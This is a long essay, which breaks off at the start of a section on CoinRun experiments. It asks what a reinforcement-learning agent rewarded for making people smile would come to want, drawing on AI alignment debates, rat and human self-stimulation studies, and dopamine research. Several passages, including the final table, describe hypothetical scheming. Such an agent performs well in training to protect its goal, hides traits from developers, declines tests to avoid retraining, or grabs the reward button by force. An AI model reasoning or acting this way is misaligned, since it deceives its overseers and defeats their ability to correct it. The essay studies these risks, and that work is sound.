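An agent that didn't care about the button could still be dangerous if it wanted as many smiles as possible over all future time. Training would produce such an agent only if four things happened. The agent would have to value smiles rather than something that comes before or after them, and this one goal would have to replace many separate habits. The goal would also have to extend past the end of the episode and survive further training. If each of these had a 70% chance given the ones before it, all four would happen about 24% of the time, though nobody knows the real chances. The failure of one step wouldn't by itself make the agent safe, since it might want something else just as strongly.

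Turner gave a tentative answer when he posed the question in *Seriously, what goes wrong with "reward the agent when it makes you smile"?* (2022). He expected the agent to learn many computations, each triggered by particular situations and steering it towards something that had accompanied reward in the past. For example, it would tell a joke when near a person. He thought it probably wouldn't value only smiles or only reward. He was also 80% confident that it is very hard to train an agent that, after reflecting on its values, would maximise only commonly discussed quantities, such as the number of diamonds or happy people. He expected agents to value odder quantities too, such as how often they have to look at a cube in a blue room.

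### Smiles, or something else in the chain

A joke leads to reward through a series of events: it amuses the person, she smiles, she notices, she presses the button, and the training program receives a number. These events nearly always happen together in ordinary training, so the agent could come to value any of them, or something earlier, such as having an audience.

One way to guess whether the agent will pursue smiles over the long run is to ask what goes along with reward most reliably. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) uses this as its main rule for predicting which goals a network will learn, and gives three ways an unintended goal can reliably go along with reward. First, the people giving the reward may repeatedly make the same mistake. If a person presses the reward button whenever she thinks a joke was clever, the agent can learn to seem clever. Second,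 the agent may come to value the machinery of the reward, such as the button or the recorded number. Third, it may come to value something that helps with many tasks, such as money.

By this rule, smiles do worse than the button, because a person can smile and forget to press it, and then the agent gets no reward. The recorded number is present every time the agent is rewarded.

An opposing argument starts from the order in which the agent learns things. One participant in the discussion of Turner's question modelled the world as a chain of causes, with the agent's actions at one end and the reward at the other. The agent starts out knowing nothing about the chain. It begins to improve its behaviour immediately, long before it can represent anything as remote as the button, so its first useful rules concern things between its actions and the reward. If such a rule tracks something that almost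 always leads to reward, the agent might collect more than 90% of the available reward without knowing where reward comes from.

Once the agent learns about the button, it might switch to a rule about button presses. The participant suggested that "friction" could prevent this, because the agent has used the old rule successfully for a long time and hardly ever tries the new one. A new rule that earns ten times as much reward would still replace the old one, but one that earns 1.1 times as much might not.

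The learning rule supports only part of this. If the established rule earns 0.9 on average, the new one earns 1.0, and the agent starts by using the new rule once in a thousand attempts, then it will use the new rule half the time after about 51,000 attempts. This is the same rough calculation as for the trash robot, with a learning rate of 0.1. If the old rule earned only 0.1, it would take about 5,600 attempts. So a slightly better rule replaces the old one on average, but slowly, and trainers might stop a real training run before then. If they don't subtract a baseline, luck can also make a rare rule so improbable that the agent practically never tries it again.

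The delay could still determine what the agent wants. The participant acknowledged that an agent capable of strategic thinking could work out which rule is better despite the friction. But such an agent might already have values by then, and it could behave well in training to protect them instead of turning itself into a reward-maximiser.

Even this model gives little reason to expect the agent to value smiles in particular. A smile leads almost directly to a press, so an agent that can represent one can probably soon represent the other. The participant thought the agent was about equally unlikely to settle on either, and more likely to settle on something further back in the causal chain, which could be very strange.

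That conclusion assumes that the agent starts with no knowledge of the world, but Turner's agent has already learned a great deal from raw data. Another participant pointed out that a pretrained language model could already explain that pressing the button gets more reward than doing what people want. The reply was that a model can know this without wanting more reward.

The participant who had raised the point then described how the knowledge might become a motive. The network would recognise its situation as the "make humans smile" problem from discussions of AI, predict what an AI in such a story would do next, and reach for the button. Turner later accepted that something similar could happen in language models.

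Pretraining could also lead the agent to pursue smiles, by a slightly different route. A network that recognises the task already has a concept of a smile from human writing and pictures, so it doesn't have to build one from pixels and button presses. If it starts by trying to make somebody smile and succeeds, the update strengthens its tendency to try. Pretraining therefore makes the first step more plausible than the chain model suggests, for both smiles and reward. It doesn't settle what the agent would count as a smile in cases unlike anything in its data, which was the problem with the molecular smiley faces.

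Another participant in the discussion doubted that anyone could predict the result, because so much depends on the exact order in which the agent learns things. One objection to the strong form of this view was that whether a child loves its family hardly depends on what it learns at primary school. But the cause a young adult chooses to work for often does depend on what they studied. An agent's interest in smiles could be like either.

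### One goal or many habits

The case for a single goal rests mostly on compactness. For example, suppose a network has 100 weights, each either on or off. If a policy works whenever 20 particular weights have the right settings, the other 80 can take any values, so 2⁸⁰ different networks carry out that policy. If another policy needs 30 weights, only 2⁷⁰ networks carry it out, 1,024 times fewer. If training finds a working network by chance, it is therefore much more likely to find one that carries out the first policy.

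In the replies to Turner, the argument's main proponent applied it to the smile agent. A general method of solving problems and a few simple goals take up much less space than a separate rule for every situation, because the agent can work out the right behaviour for each situation when it gets there. The proponent guessed that some tens of simple proxies generate all human values, and that training would probably give a network even fewer. These goals would have to agree with reward almost perfectly in training, but they need not be smiles or button presses. On this view, we can more or less rule out Turner's collection of habits.

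A supporter of the argument added that it applies only if the agent trains on a huge variety of tasks. If the agent's only task is to make people smile, a general method doesn't help it, and it is more likely to form habits. Turner's agent faces increasingly difficult tasks until it is generally intelligent, so it probably meets this condition.

The same supporter later changed sides. *Gradient descent doesn't select for inner search* argues that the compactness argument ignores the computation needed to search through possible plans. With ten actions to choose from at each step, looking six steps ahead means considering a million futures, while a habit needs only one look at the situation. A short program that does a lot of computation is ideal if computing power is unlimited. But a trained network has a fixed amount of computation for each step, and whatever it uses for search it can't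 use for a better policy. The essay suggests that the best program under this limit might well be a "diffuse bundle of heuristics". The argument applies only to search, though, and a network might pursue a goal in some other way.

Turner similarly argued that an agent that searched from scratch in every situation would keep running out of time, so it should store the answers it needs often. He also noted that a single pass through most networks contains no loops, which makes search awkward, although his own agent has a memory that carries over between steps. Humans, the only general intelligences we know of, also don't search in every situation for the best way to achieve one simple objective.

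Another critic doubted that neural networks are biased toward short programs. Training tends to settle on weights that can change slightly with little effect on performance. Such networks may contain quite different sets of rules of thumb that all perform about equally well.

The proponent answered by dropping the word "search". On the revised account, compactness favours a small number of problem-solving routines that will work towards whatever goal they are given. These could include stored answers and tricks that suit a particular environment. Turner replied that this was roughly what he had meant. The two now mostly agreed about how the agent solves problems, but this did not settle how many goals it would have.

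One participant argued that goals can be compact and still depend on the situation. The agent could have a goal generator, which produces a goal from a description of the agent's surroundings. It might produce "stop the crying" in front of a crying child, "get a laugh" at a party, and nothing in an empty building. The generator would not itself be a goal, just as a language model is not a collection of sentences. It would take much less space than a list of goals for every occasion.

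Supporters of the compactness argument reasonably answered that someone who tries to win at both chess and football has different aims in each, but still wants to win. "I want to win" becomes "I want to win this game" and then "I want to make this move", with no clear point at which goals stop and plans begin.

The difference matters for the smile agent, though. Suppose it can spend this evening either entertaining ten people or preparing something that will entertain a thousand people next year. An agent that wants smiles in general can compare these options. A generator that only sets aims for the present scene gives the agent no way to compare them, however cleverly it pursues each aim. I think compactness is a good reason to expect a capable agent to have a general method for solving problems, but a weaker reason to expect it to apply that method to a single goal. Several goals take more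 space than one, but goals that suit the situation save the agent a lot of thinking.

Some researchers accept that early agents will have habits like the ones Turner described but expect these to merge as the agents become more intelligent. A network that has learned to get smiles from children, pensioners and commuters might start to represent what these cases have in common and aim for that. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* gives the example of InstructGPT, a language model that OpenAI trained to follow instructions in English. It also followed them in French, which suggests that it had learned something like obedience in general. Similarly, humans grow up wanting the approval of the people around them, and some go on to seek it from millions of strangers or from later generations.

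This makes it plausible that the agent would have a broad goal, but it could have other goals too, just as people who want to be admired by future generations usually also want everyday things like food.

An agent with a single mistaken goal is also worse than an agent made of habits, because it could pursue that goal competently in an unfamiliar place, where habits tend to fail clumsily. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* describes a program called PlaNet, which learns to predict what its actions will lead to and, separately, how much reward each resulting situation would bring. It then picks the plan with the highest predicted total reward. If its model of reward is systematically wrong, improving its predictions about the world just makes it better at reaching the wrong target.

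### Past the end of the evening

Suppose the agent does end up with one goal, and the goal concerns smiles. If each episode lasts one evening, smiles on later evenings add nothing to the returns that shape the agent, so it might seem that the agent won't care about them.

Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who wrote a report on whether AIs would fake good behaviour during training, explains why this doesn't follow. In *Two concepts of an "episode"*, he imagines developers who train a model to collect as many gold coins as it can in ten minutes. The model could learn to want gold coins over all time, because in training this goal might lead to the same behaviour as wanting them only within the ten minutes.

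Carlsmith thinks long-run goals might arise naturally because goals don't usually come with a deadline. If a model has five minutes to solve a mathematics problem, it may still want somebody to solve the problem after the five minutes are up. Training would have to add something to make the model stop caring at that point. Networks may also tend to learn simple goals, and "make people smile" looks simpler than "make people smile before ten o'clock tonight".

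But a goal can lack a deadline without being a goal to maximize a total over all time. "Make this person smile" has no deadline, and the agent has achieved it once she smiles. Carlsmith gives the example of a model that cares whether its answer is honest and doesn't care at all what happens afterwards. To have a long-run proxy goal in the full sense, the smile agent has to want the total number of smiles to keep growing. The examples from training don't require this, because an agent that wants each person it meets to smile would do just as well. The argument from missing deadlines therefore supports goals that *can* extend beyond the episode much better than it supports an unlimited desire for smiles.

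Carlsmith also gives reasons to expect that the model would not care about the long run. The training updates put no direct pressure on it to care about later consequences, and they penalise this concern whenever it lowers the reward. A model given five minutes to solve a problem would get a low score if it spent them writing an appeal for future generations to solve it. Similarly, if the smile agent spends its evening planning a comedy festival for the next decade, the people in front of it won't smile.

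The agent's idea of time may also differ from ours. In a simulation, it might learn that it has 200 steps to get a smile. If it later acts in the real world and has to wait for people to reply, 200 steps could last ten minutes or most of a year. Carlsmith sees this uncertainty as a reason to think long-run goals are more likely, because a goal stays within the episode only if the agent's unit of time happens to match the one that matters for training.

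Trainers can also be wrong about where the episode ends. Carlsmith distinguishes the unit trainers call an episode from the period over which consequences can actually influence the updates. For a training run from January to July, this period could be as long as six months.

Suppose an agent can end each evening either by telling one more joke, for a reward of 1, or by writing new material that will earn it an extra 10 the next evening. Always writing would earn it 10 an evening, while always telling the extra joke would earn it 1. But its trainers treat each evening as an episode, and policy-gradient updates that count only that evening's reward favour the joke, because it earns the agent 1 more that evening whatever it did the evening before.

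In 2020, David Krueger and colleagues gave simple agents a choice with this structure, in experiments that Carlsmith describes. Ordinary policy-gradient agents learned to take the immediate reward. Some Q-learning agents learned to provide for the next day almost 90% of the time, even though their algorithm ignored rewards in later episodes. A Q-learner that usually provides for the next day has usually done so the day before too, and the resulting benefit raises its estimate of the value of providing.

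Krueger and colleagues also found that a form of population-based training, which compares whole agents and keeps the successful ones, favoured agents that prepared for the future. This matters for the smile agent because Turner suggested using population-based self-play to keep its tasks difficult. If the trainers keep whichever agents get the most smiles at the end of a month, they select for agents that use early evenings to prepare for later ones. Carlsmith notes that, depending on the details, this selection may be much weaker than the pressure from the updates themselves. It would still favour agents that look further ahead than one evening, though it gives them no reason to care about the next century.

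### Would further training remove it?

A goal that extends beyond the episode has to survive all later training. Removing it could be fairly easy before the agent understands that it is in training. Carlsmith suggests offering the gold-coin model a choice between more coins now and more coins later, and updating against it when it chooses later. Trainers could similarly offer the smile agent one smile tonight or ten tomorrow.

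Even without such tests, a long-run goal might slightly reduce the agent's reward. Suppose thoughts about the distant future distract it in 99% of its attempts and lower its return in those attempts from 1 to 0.98. With a learning rate of 0.1, the same rough calculation shows the share of distracted attempts falling to 50% after about 27,000 attempts. If the thoughts don't lower its return, the updates won't tend to remove them.

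But once an agent that wants smiles over all time understands what the trainers are doing, it can recognise the choice between one smile tonight and more smiles tomorrow as a test. It can then take the smile tonight so that the trainers don't change its goal. In *The goal guarding hypothesis*, Carlsmith considers how an agent might conclude that earning high reward in training is the best way to achieve a goal beyond the episode. He calls the agent a schemer if it seeks that reward to gain power for itself or other AIs later.

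If an agent's goal is large enough, it can have reason to behave well and wait for a chance to pursue that goal, even when this probably won't work. An agent that thinks waiting gives it a one-in-a-million chance of eventually producing a billion smiles should expect 1,000 smiles on average from waiting. That is better than breaking the rules now for five extra smiles and then being thoroughly retrained. An agent that wants only immediate smiles has no reason to wait. Waiting also helps only if the goal lasts until the chance comes, and training might gradually remove it even while the agent behaves well.

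Carlsmith considers a second possibility, in which training creates the long-run goal because the goal leads to better behaviour in training. The smile agent might like its own favourite jokes a little too much and earn a reward of 0.8. If it wanted something in the distant future, it would hide this preference and earn 1. But gradient updates make only tiny changes. An agent that cares about the next three hours and one minute probably earns the same 0.8 as one that cares about the next three hours, so there may be no gradual route from the short-run goal to the long-run one. Carlsmith compares this to turning a man who wants to spend time with his family into someone devoted to the far future by slightly adjusting his synapses. He doesn't rule out such a route, since people have also found it hard to believe that eyes could evolve in small steps.

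The long-run goal might also start as one weak motive among many. If it leads to careful, successful behaviour a few times, the updates can gradually strengthen it, which avoids the problem.

### Motives that lead to the same behaviour

Alex Mallen and Buck Shlegeris's behavioural selection model is meant to cover all these candidates in one framework. In the model, a "cognitive pattern" is any piece of an AI's thinking that can influence what it does, such as "tell a joke to a bored person" or "do whatever gets the button pressed". The central question is which patterns lead to actions that cause those same patterns to keep their influence after training.

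Mallen and Shlegeris draw the possible consequences of an action as a graph with arrows from causes to effects. A simplified version for the smile agent is

joke → smile → button press → reward → update → influence after training → whatever the agent does with that influence

A pattern can aim at any point in this chain, and Redwood Research's essay describes three families of patterns. Fitness-seekers aim at influence after training, or at something just before it in the chain, such as reward. Schemers aim at the last point in the chain and want influence as a means to it. Kludges are patchworks of motives from earlier in the chain that together happen to earn a high reward. Turner's collection of habits would be a kludge.

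With strong enough selection, all three families behave almost identically during training, so which one emerges depends on other factors, such as which motive is simplest for the network to represent.

Redwood Research gives one reason to expect fitness-seekers instead of schemers. A schemer has to keep reasoning that reward is useful for its long-term goal and that it should stop pursuing reward if this changes. In training this never changes, so the second part of the reasoning never affects the schemer's behavior and might disappear. That would leave an agent that just pursues reward. This is plausible if unused reasoning takes up time or weights that the network could use for something else. If it doesn't, the reasoning can persist.

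Most discussions of fitness-seekers focus on an agent that wants a high reward in the current episode. The smile agent would then try to get as many presses as possible this evening, whether by telling jokes or by using force, and would not care about tomorrow's presses.

An agent could instead want a high return for its present action. If there is a single, undiscounted reward at the end, this agent acts the same way as one that wants the final reward. Their behavior differs when trainers credit actions separately. Suppose flattery as an opening line gets a bonus of 0.5, which counts only towards the return of that line, but lowers the expected reward at the end of the evening from 1 to 0.7. An agent that wants the final reward avoids flattery, while one that wants a high return for its opening line flatters the person, because 0.7 plus the bonus is 1.2, which is more than 1. Redwood Research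 calls this second kind of agent perfectly selfish, since it chooses each action only for that action's own return. It might be safer, because taking over the world in a single action is close to impossible, but the agent could still find ways to cooperate across separate actions.

A third kind of agent wants influence after training for its own sake, even if that means giving up some reward. Training can favour this motive because trainers often limit how much any one result can change the policy. Suppose a risky joke has a one-in-ten chance of a return of 10, and a safe joke always returns 0.9. An agent that wants high returns prefers the risky joke, which returns 1 on average. But if the limit makes a return of 10 count no more than a return of 1, the risky joke gets an average reinforcement of 0.1 and the safe joke gets 0.9, so a pattern that led the agent to choose the safe joke would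 spread faster.

Selection by people could favour this third kind of agent, which wants influence, even more. If developers discard every agent that grabs the button in a test, the agents they keep will include those that wanted the button but cared more about passing. An agent that wants influence resembles a schemer, but it cares about the period over which developers select and use it, not about what happens decades later.

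Whether the agent has any of these general motives, or only habits, may depend on how varied its training is. A toy mathematical model of this starts from an agent that thinks about reward with probability p. It earns R on average when it does and L when it relies on skills specific to the task, so its average reward is

p × R + (1 − p) × L

The updates raise the log-odds of p, log(p/(1 − p)), at a rate proportional to p(1 − p)(R − L). Meanwhile, practice raises L. If L catches up with R while p is still small, thinking about reward loses its advantage and stays rare.

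More tasks change the outcome if thinking about reward carries over from one task to the next but the specific skills don't. With 100 tasks, the log-odds then rise up to 100 times as fast, while L rises no faster than before. In a simplified case, R stays at 0.9, L starts at 0.5, and both kinds of learning are otherwise equally fast. If the agent initially thinks about reward in one of every hundred attempts, this way of thinking prevails with about 60 tasks or more. The number of tasks needed rises to about 570 if the agent starts at one in a thousand, and to about 5,700 at one in ten thousand.

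The toy model assumes that thinking about reward helps and that other skills don't carry over between tasks. Both assumptions are doubtful. Arithmetic and good timing in jokes, for example, both help with many tasks. The model's author advises against taking its details seriously and proposes tests on small language models.

Turner's agent is rewarded on the same criterion in every task. Whether it is juggling or telling stories, it gets a press when the person smiles. "Get a smile" therefore carries over from task to task just as well as "get a reward", and varied training would favour both over separate habits for each task, without favouring one over the other. By contrast, when a language model is rewarded for correct proofs, working programs and polite answers, only reward, or something close to it, is common to all the tasks.

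### What the agent makes of its own motives

The behavioural selection model leaves out reflection, which Mallen has since acknowledged as its most important omission. He says reflection might be the main source of what AI systems come to want. He also expects that once AI systems can work and communicate for long enough, they will pick up motives from one another, as people do from their culture.

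Reflection could turn habits into a long-run goal without further updates from training. The smile agent might notice that it tells jokes to bored people and pulls faces at crying children, and conclude that it really wants as many smiles as possible, for ever. Carlsmith describes this route for the gold-coin model and compares it to people whose study of ethics leads them to devote themselves to the far future. He is cautious about the comparison, because many people never examine their motives like this, and many who do still choose short-term goals. The agent might equally conclude that it likes cheering up whoever is in front of it.

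Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* points out that agents that want reward may be especially likely to reconsider what they want. Once developers stop training such an agent, there may be no reward left to pursue. It could act as though it were still in training, fall back on its other motives, or think about what to want instead. Any long-term goal that appears during this process has an advantage over other motives, because an agent with a long-term goal has a reason to preserve it, while an agent that wants reward now has little reason to care what it will want next year.

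The candidates for the smile agent should therefore behave alike in training and differently elsewhere. In the third column of the table below, the person offers the agent control of the button for one evening. The agent believes her, but expects her to retrain it afterwards if it accepts. In the fourth column, people are still in the building, but nobody will watch the webcam, press the button or update the network for a year.

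| What the agent has | In training | When the person offers it the button | When nobody will be watching for a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Habits tied to situations | Tells jokes near people | Probably ignores the offer | Tells jokes to anyone who comes near and does little in empty rooms |
| A liking for laughter | Tells jokes | Ignores the offer | Seeks out laughter, perhaps including recordings |
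| A wish for smiles from the people present | Tells jokes | Ignores the offer | Carries on entertaining people, with no larger plan |
| A wish for reward in this episode | Tells the jokes that earn the most | Accepts and presses all evening | Hard to predict: it may act as if someone will still score it, try to reach the button, or turn to other motives |
| A wish for a high return on the present action | Does the same, except where trainers credit actions separately | Accepts and presses | Equally hard to predict, with less cooperation between one action and the next |
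| A wish for influence after training | Tells the jokes that earn the most and tries to pass every test | Declines, to avoid retraining | Tries to make sure that people keep using it, and hides anything that might put them off |
| A wish for smiles over all future time, with an understanding of training | Tells the jokes that earn the most, so that its goal survives | Declines, unless the button would help it prevent the retraining | Uses the year to gain resources and secure far more smiles later |

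## Evidence from animals and people

Nobody has built Turner's agent, but animals and people also learn from reward, and researchers have sometimes let them trigger the reward themselves. Brains differ from trained networks in many ways, so these experiments are better evidence of what can happen to a learner than of what would happen to the smile agent.

### Rats that stimulated their own brains

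Wireheading gets its name from experiments that James Olds began at McGill University in the early 1950s. He put an electrode into a rat's brain, missed the area he was aiming for, and let the rat loose in a box. According to the National Academy of Sciences' *James Olds* (1999), he used a hand-held button to send a quarter-second current to the electrode, and noticed that the rat kept going back to where it had received the last shock.

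HedWeb's *James Olds* reprints Olds's 1956 account of rewarding a rat with brain stimulation. Within five minutes, he could lead the rat to another corner by rewarding each step in that direction. He then withheld food for 24 hours and put the rat on a T-shaped platform with food at the end of each arm and brain stimulation halfway along the right one. The rat learned to go to the halfway point and never went on to the food.

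In *Positive reinforcement produced by electrical stimulation of septal area and other regions*, Olds and Milner (1954) let rats stimulate their own brains by pressing a lever. For three hours, each press delivered an electric current, and for another 30 minutes the lever did nothing. Olds and Milner recorded the share of 30-second intervals in which the rat pressed at least once. If this share was higher with the current on, they concluded that stimulation at that site was rewarding (NeuWrite West, *Olds & Milner, 1954*).

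*Self-Stimulation of the Brain* (Olds, 1958) reports how often rats stepped on a pedal that could send electric current to their brains. With the current off, they stepped on it about 25 times in the first hour, because it was under the only opening in the box, and about five times an hour or less after that. With the current on, the rate ranged from about 200 to 7,000 an hour, depending on which part of the brain received it. One rat kept up more than 2,000 an hour for 26 hours, slept, and resumed at the same rate.

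Olds first suspected that the small box made the rats press compulsively, so he made them run through a maze to reach the pedal. Their first run of each day, before any current, took over 100 seconds on the first day and about 12 on the fourth. Well-fed rats also crossed an electrified floor to get more stimulation, and they put up with more pain for it than rats that had gone 24 hours without food would for a meal.

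These rats controlled a reward process and used it whether or not they had eaten. But an experimenter had installed the wire, and the rats discovered its effect by accident. Turner already accepted that a robot that bumps into its reward button will learn to press it again. The experiments can't show whether an animal that understood what the wire did, but had never felt the current, would seek it out.

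The result also depended on where the electrode was. Rats with electrodes in the hypothalamus, deep in the brain, kept pressing until they were exhausted. A rat with an electrode further forward pressed 1,000 times a day, whether it had one hour or all 24.

### People with electrodes

*Compulsive thalamic self-stimulation* (Portenoy, Jarden and colleagues, 1986) describes a 48-year-old woman with an electrode in her thalamus. Doctors had implanted it to treat chronic pain, and she found that it also produced erotic sensations. At her worst she used the stimulator all day, neglected her family and her hygiene, and developed an ulcer on the finger she used to turn the dial. She carried on despite episodes of abnormal heart rhythm, and often tampered with the device to make it stronger. She sometimes begged others to limit her access to it, but each time she soon demanded it back (quoted in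 Mind Hacks, *Erotic self-stimulation and brain implants*, 2008).

Mind Hacks mentions similar cases, including a man with Parkinson's disease who grew fond of the morphine-like feeling he got from switching his electrode off and on. Doctors publish such cases because they are unusual, so they don't show how common this behavior would be among people with the same electrode. But the woman's case adds to the evidence from rats because she knew what the device was, and she both tampered with it to get more reward and tried to have it taken away.

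### Does the animal want what the lever brings?

An animal might press a lever because it wants what comes next, or only because pressing the lever in that box has become a habit. Psychologists distinguish the two with a test called outcome devaluation. In 1981 Adams and Dickinson trained hungry rats to press a lever for sugar pellets. They then fed the rats pellets away from the lever and made them ill afterwards, so that the rats no longer wanted the pellets. Finally, they gave the rats the lever again but no pellets.

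The test must leave out the pellets, because otherwise the rat could learn from their nasty taste to stop pressing, whatever had made it press before. Without pellets, it can stop early only by combining two things it already knows, that pressing brings pellets and that pellets are now bad. A rat that does this is choosing the action for its consequence, while one that presses as much as before has a habit tied to the situation.

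The amount of training can change the result. In 1982 Adams compared rats that had earned 100 pellets with rats that had earned 500. After devaluation, the 100-pellet rats pressed less than rats that still liked the pellets, while the 500-pellet rats pressed just as much. But Colwill and Rescorla reported contrasting results later in the 1980s.

Dickinson argued that habits depend on whether the animal still experiences a link between how much it does and how much it gets, not on the amount of training itself. Suppose one lever gives a pellet for every tenth press and another gives at most one pellet a minute. A rat that goes from 20 presses a minute to 40 gets twice as many pellets from the first lever but almost no more from the second, so the second should produce habits sooner. A rat that has settled into pressing at a steady rate also no longer sees what happens when it presses less.

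Whether practice turns purposeful actions into habits is much less clear in people. Tricomi and colleagues reported such a shift in 2009, but *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits* (de Wit, Kindt and colleagues, 2018) describes five failed attempts to produce habits in the laboratory. *The degraded contingency test fails to detect habit induction in humans* (Molinero, Martínez-López and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar failure with a different test, in which responding prevents the reward instead of earning it.

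Some researchers explain the failures by suggesting that people's behaviour in these tasks becomes as habitual as it can get after very little training. *The evaluation of devaluation* (2026) instead attributes them to the test: people may keep responding for a snack because the experimenters haven't really put them off it. A preregistered experiment that used money instead of food again found no effect of longer training. The first explanation implies that people form habits almost immediately, while the second implies that the experiments have hardly produced any.

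Trainers could run a version of this test on the smile agent by teaching it in a separate setting that smiles are now bad, freezing its weights, and seeing whether it still tells jokes to bored people. If it stopped, we could rule out a simple habit of joking. We still wouldn't know whether it had wanted smiles or reward, because the new lesson would have changed what it expected from both. The same problem arises with rats, because a pellet that makes them ill no longer tastes good or rewards them.

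### Dopamine as a teaching signal

It is tempting to treat dopamine, a chemical that some brain cells release, as the brain's reward signal, and to conclude that animals want dopamine. But on the usual account, brief bursts of dopamine correspond to a prediction error, the gap that temporal-difference learning tries to close:

δ = r + γV(next situation) − V(present situation)

A prediction error is the difference between the reward an agent receives and the reward it expected. Suppose an agent is rewarded with 1 whenever someone smiles at its joke, and at first expects no reward. The first smile produces an error of 1. Once the agent has learned to expect the smile, the reward is still 1 but the error is 0, and a missing smile produces an error of −1. If the agent wanted high errors, it would do best to keep forgetting that its jokes work. The error is therefore more like the size of a training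 update than a prize.

Millard, Hoang and colleagues (2024), in *Cognitive representations of intracranial self-stimulation of midbrain dopamine neurons depend on stimulation*, tested whether rats will work to have their dopamine neurons stimulated. They made the neurons respond to light, then activated them in one-second bursts at either 20 pulses a second, which is close to the natural rate for a prediction error, or 50, which is unnaturally fast. One lever delivered stimulation and another sugar pellets, and the number of presses each required rose from one to an average of ten. The five rats on the fast rate worked about as hard for stimulation as for sugar. The six on the slow rate pressed for stimulation when one press was enough, but lost interest as the requirement rose, although they kept working for sugar.

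Stimulation at the slow rate still helped rats learn about food. In a separate experiment, Millard and colleagues added a sound to a light that nine rats had already learned to associate with food. Rats usually learn little about such a sound, because the light already predicts the food. When the slow stimulation accompanied the food, however, they learned to look for food when they heard the sound. They did this less after the researchers had made that food unattractive, so they had apparently learned that the sound predicted it.

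These groups were small, and the difference in response to the sound was barely statistically significant. But if the result holds, an animal can learn what to expect from a signal without being willing to work hard for the signal itself. The rats on the fast rate show that animals can still come to work for an artificially strong version of it.

### Wanting without liking

Neuroscientists used to think that dopamine produced pleasure. *The Incentive-Sensitization Theory of Addiction 30 Years On* (Robinson and Berridge, 2024) explains why the field abandoned this view. Rats lick their lips at sweet tastes and gape at bitter ones, much as human babies do. Rats that had lost 98–99% of the dopamine in two brain areas involved in reward never ate or pursued anything of their own accord, but they licked their lips as usual when somebody put sugar solution in their mouths. Stimulating the dopamine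 system makes rats pursue more food without seeming to enjoy it more. Robinson and Berridge therefore distinguish "wanting", a dopamine-dependent pull towards something, from "liking", the pleasure of having it.

People can also want things without liking them. According to *Evolving Concepts of Emotion and Motivation*, a 2018 review by Berridge, at least 15% of patients who take certain newer drugs for Parkinson's disease develop compulsions, such as gambling or shopping. These drugs act directly on dopamine receptors. The patients don't seem to get more pleasure from what they pursue, and the compulsions typically fade when doctors reduce the dose.

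Robinson and Berridge also describe cocaine users who could press one button for salt water or another for a dose of cocaine too small to feel. The users said both buttons were worthless, but they pressed the cocaine button more. They can't have chosen it to get cocaine, because they didn't believe it delivered any. The drug had reinforced their behaviour without giving them a goal they knew about, as Turner says reward can do to a network.

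It isn't obvious what in a brain corresponds to the reward number in training, because prediction errors change what an animal learns, wanting draws it towards things, and liking is its enjoyment of them. A person can reject all of these on reflection, as the woman with the electrode seems to have done when she asked for less access to the stimulator. Neither the dopamine account nor the work on wanting shows that people value their brain's reward signal. But people aren't necessarily safe from its influence, since she went on using the stimulator.

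### Turning down drugs

Turner's side of the debate often points out that most people avoid addictive drugs even though they know the drugs would be rewarding. This suggests that a learner can understand its reward without pursuing it.

Paul Christiano thought people were weak evidence on this question, because a human brain contains much besides reinforcement learning. He gave the examples of wanting one's children to succeed and fearing death, which don't look learned from a reward signal. Turner replied that he wasn't claiming people are pure reinforcement learners. Steven Byrnes added that the program for an artificial agent also contains much besides reward, such as the part that learns to predict the world, and people still call it a reinforcement learner. He thought our built-in rewards have an outsized influence on our goals but aren't the only influence. But he would have claimed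 only that an agent won't *necessarily* try to maximise reward.

Byrnes also thought that an agent might decline a first dose of cocaine to protect what it already cares about, just as Turner's raspberry-picker stays out of the blueberry maze.

Refusing heroin is weak evidence that people value something other than reward, because an agent that cared only about reward might refuse it too. Suppose heroin brought 10 units of reward a day for one year and nothing for the next 49, while ordinary life brought 1 a day for all 50 years. Ordinary life would then bring five times as much in total. People who refuse may also be thinking of the law, the cost or their families. Of those who do try heroin, Robinson and Berridge estimate that 25–40% become addicted.

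A fairer case would be a safe and permanent source of reward. Brian Tomasik (2014) considers a machine that would make you believe that you, your family and the world were all perfectly happy. He models a parent who counts their own happiness in full and each child's at half. If using the machine raised the parent's happiness from 6 to 10 but neglect lowered each of two children's from 8 to 3, the total would fall from 14 to 13, and the parent would refuse. This explains the refusal well, but Tomasik assumes that the parent already cares about the children. The dispute is over whether training would give the smile agent anything comparable.

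Tomasik also gives a reason to expect people to resist better than a new kind of agent. If a drug is common where animals live, evolution eventually favours those that don't find it very rewarding. Boredom also helps, by stopping an animal from pursuing one source of reward for so long that it dies of thirst. The smile agent has no ancestors that went through this selection. I think this difference strengthens Christiano's objection, because human resistance may come partly from what he said brains have besides reinforcement learning.

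### What evolution selected for

The other analogy treats evolution as the training process. Evolution selected people for how many copies of their genes they passed on, but people don't care only about that. They want food, sex, friends and many other things that went along with having descendants, and they use contraception. So selecting for something doesn't necessarily produce a mind that aims at it.

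Christiano considered this much stronger than the argument from drugs. He agreed that people don't effectively maximise their genetic success, but he didn't see how this supported the particular failure Turner had in mind. He also thought people have a fairly strong desire for healthy, successful grandchildren, and that more selection would strengthen it. Turner answered that he needed only one counterexample. If "we selected for it, so the agent wants it" fails for evolution, it isn't a valid argument that an agent will want reward, though that conclusion could still be true.

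I think Turner is right about the logic, but we can't tell from one example how often selection fails in this way. An important weakness of the comparison is that the smile agent comes to understand its reward during training, whereas for almost all of human history nobody had the concept of a gene, so nobody could have aimed to spread theirs.

People now understand genes, and most haven't made spreading them their goal, which is some evidence that goals can survive learning what one was selected for. But evolution has had little time to respond. Suppose that 1% of people tried to have as many descendants as possible, had 10% more surviving children than everyone else as a result, and always passed the aim on to their children. They would still take about 48 generations, or some 1,200 years, to become half the population. We therefore can't learn from people what would happen to an agent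 whose training continued long after it understood its reward.

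## Experiments with small trained agents

A researcher who trains a small agent can choose what accompanies its reward and then separate the two, which nobody can do with evolution. All but one of the experiments below date from 2016 to 2023, and their agents were far simpler than today's systems.

### Which proxy an agent learns

In the video game CoinRun, a character starts at the left end of a level and has to get past obstacles and enemies to reach a coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Langosco, Koch and colleagues trained agents on 100,000 randomly generated levels for 200 million steps. They used proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a policy-gradient method that limits the size of each update. The agents received a reward of 10 for reaching the coin and no other reward. In every training level, the coin was against the wall at the right-hand end.

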